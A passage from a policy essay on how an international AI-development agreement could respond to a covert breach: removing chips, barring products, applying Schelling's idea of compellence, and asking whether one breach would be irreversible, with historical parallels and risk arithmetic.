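The offender still needs chips to use the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, needs at least 25 H100s to hold one copy. The 500,000 chips in Plan A's covert project could hold 20,000 copies, each doing separate work. If inspectors removed all but the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, the offender could not run the model at one byte per weight. It could compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and fit one copy on 13 chips. Removing the chips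 would therefore reverse much of the gain, cutting the offender from thousands of copies to about one, even if it kept the weights.

Removing the chips works less well if the model is very good at AI research, since it might find methods that need far less hardware. Scher and colleagues raise this danger and warn that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement has to control the use of AI as well as its training. Their draft mainly covers training, and they expect controls on use to be more invasive. They also discuss a harsher scheme that would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to intervene, but everyone who used those chips for permitted work would lose them too.

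If a covert project discovered a more efficient way to build AI, its researchers would still know it after inspectors had removed all the equipment. The gain could be large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in one step. Other governments could publish the new method to end the offender's monopoly on it, but they would also be giving it to anyone who later wanted to break the agreement.

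A model loses relative value as others improve. Under Plan A, the monitored companies might overtake an offender within a few years, but under MIRI's freeze the offender would keep its advantage as long as everyone else complied.

### Barring products instead of refusing recognition

Japan wanted other governments to recognize Manchukuo because a state needs loans, treaties and contracts that foreign courts will uphold. An AI model built in breach of the limits works equally well whether or not anyone accepts its owner's right to it. Refusing to recognize Manchukuo also preserved China's claim to the territory, whereas an AI breach would take nothing that anyone could later ask to have back.

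The closest substitute would be to bar the offender's AI products from foreign markets. That would cost it revenue, but it would not stop its armed forces or its own researchers from using the model. A product ban can also be easy to get around. Italy's data-protection regulator blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could still run the model.

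Goods designed with the model's help would be harder to bar than the model itself. A medicine carries no mark of the system that discovered it, so customs officers and patent offices would have to rely on the offender's word or on intelligence reports. A government that refused an effective cancer drug would harm its own patients as well as the offender.

Exclusion from scientific cooperation would be easier to maintain because the other members control it, but, like exclusion from shared data centres, it would have little effect on the United States or China. Refusing to recognise territorial gains made them easier to reverse later, whereas these measures could only reduce the value of an AI gain while the violator held it.

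### Deterring a breach and compelling its reversal

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Thomas Schelling distinguishes deterrence from "compellence". A government deters an opponent by saying what it will do if he crosses a line and then waiting, but to compel him it has to start something painful and keep it up until he acts. Compellence needs a deadline, a clear statement of how much he must do, and a believable promise that the pressure will stop when he has done it. Giving in to compellence is also more humiliating, because everybody can see it, whereas a deterred government can say it never meant to act.

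Schelling uses the Cuban missile crisis as his example of compellence that worked. American warnings failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, so in October 1962 President Kennedy put warships around the island and gave the Soviet government about two days to decide whether to turn its freighters back. The blockade could not remove the missiles, but it showed that the United States was prepared to act. The Soviet Union then shipped the missiles home, and American aircraft photographed them on the decks.

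Economic pressure has also reversed a territorial gain. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France hoped to annex. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley. The army depended entirely on those supplies, and it withdrew.

A coalition could make a similar demand about chips, since inspectors could count them as they left the building. If it demanded the deletion of a model, neither side could show that the offender had complied, so the coalition would not know when to end its pressure and the offender would have little reason to comply. Iraq faced this problem after the Gulf War. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its remaining banned weapons, so it could not later prove that they were gone, and UN sanctions lasted until 2003.

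Schelling suggests taking hostages or pledges when compliance has to continue after the pressure ends. Data centres in third countries or the kill switches in Plan A could serve as such pledges, because they would let the coalition punish a relapse without starting a new crisis.

Schelling writes that if nobody can undo the forbidden act, a failure of deterrence is final and "there is no second chance". Copying a finished set of weights is close to irreversible. Building the site and carrying out a series of training runs take time, and Schelling thinks a threat can still work after a slow advance has begun, if the offender had underestimated the resistance. That is another reason to attach penalties to the early stages.

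Schelling says that reprisals "cannot undo the deed" but can leave the offender with a net loss and so discourage a repetition. The League gave up this deterrent over Abyssinia when it ended sanctions against Italy ten weeks after Addis Ababa fell. Its members wanted to trade with Italy again, and the sanctions could no longer save Abyssinia. Members of an AI regime would also be tempted to lift penalties, especially if the offender had useful products to sell. Penalties would deter better if they ran for a fixed number of years without needing a vote to renew them.

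### Whether one failure would be final

The League failed over Manchuria in 1931. It did better in 1935 but failed again. It acted a third time in December 1939, expelling the Soviet Union for invading Finland.

An AI agreement has to be much more reliable if states cannot recover from a breach. If the chance of a successful breach is 2% a year, the chance of at least one over twenty years is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. That record is poor but tolerable if states can recover, but if a single breach is final, the agreement has a one-in-three chance of failing completely. To reduce that chance to 5%, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.26%, nearly eight times lower.

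Scher and colleagues regard failure as irreversible if it produces a superintelligence that nobody controls. They write that humanity could probably survive the wars, misuse and economic upheaval that powerful AI might cause, and they reserve the word "irreversible" for systems able to disempower people permanently. They also cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. In that survey, 38% put the chance at 10% or more, while most put it lower. Other people worry that a state with a decisive lead could prevent anyone from ever catching up.

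The case for recovery rests partly on how short leads in AI have been. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on many tests. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's answers. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Chan's testimony in April 2026 put the gap at several months or more, which is consistent with that estimate.

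Longer leads have not always been decisive either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or from building its own bomb.

These examples are weaker evidence that rivals could catch up with a covert project. DeepSeek could read published research and query its rivals' models, but a secret project would publish nothing and might let nobody use its system. Its rivals would also be obeying the limits, so they could catch up only by abandoning the agreement. A short lead could also matter more than it has so far. If AI systems made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would amount to nearly six years of progress at the old speed. And if the danger is a system that escapes control, a rival that caught up would only add a second dangerous system.

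A government that is unsure whether a breach would be final can estimate the probability. If it thinks one successful breach in five would be final, and keeps the earlier figure of 2% a year for successful breaches, the yearly risk of a final breach is 0.4%, or about 8% over twenty years. That is much lower than 33% but still above the 5% target, and only preventing more breaches would reduce it, because planning for recovery doesn't help when a breach is final.
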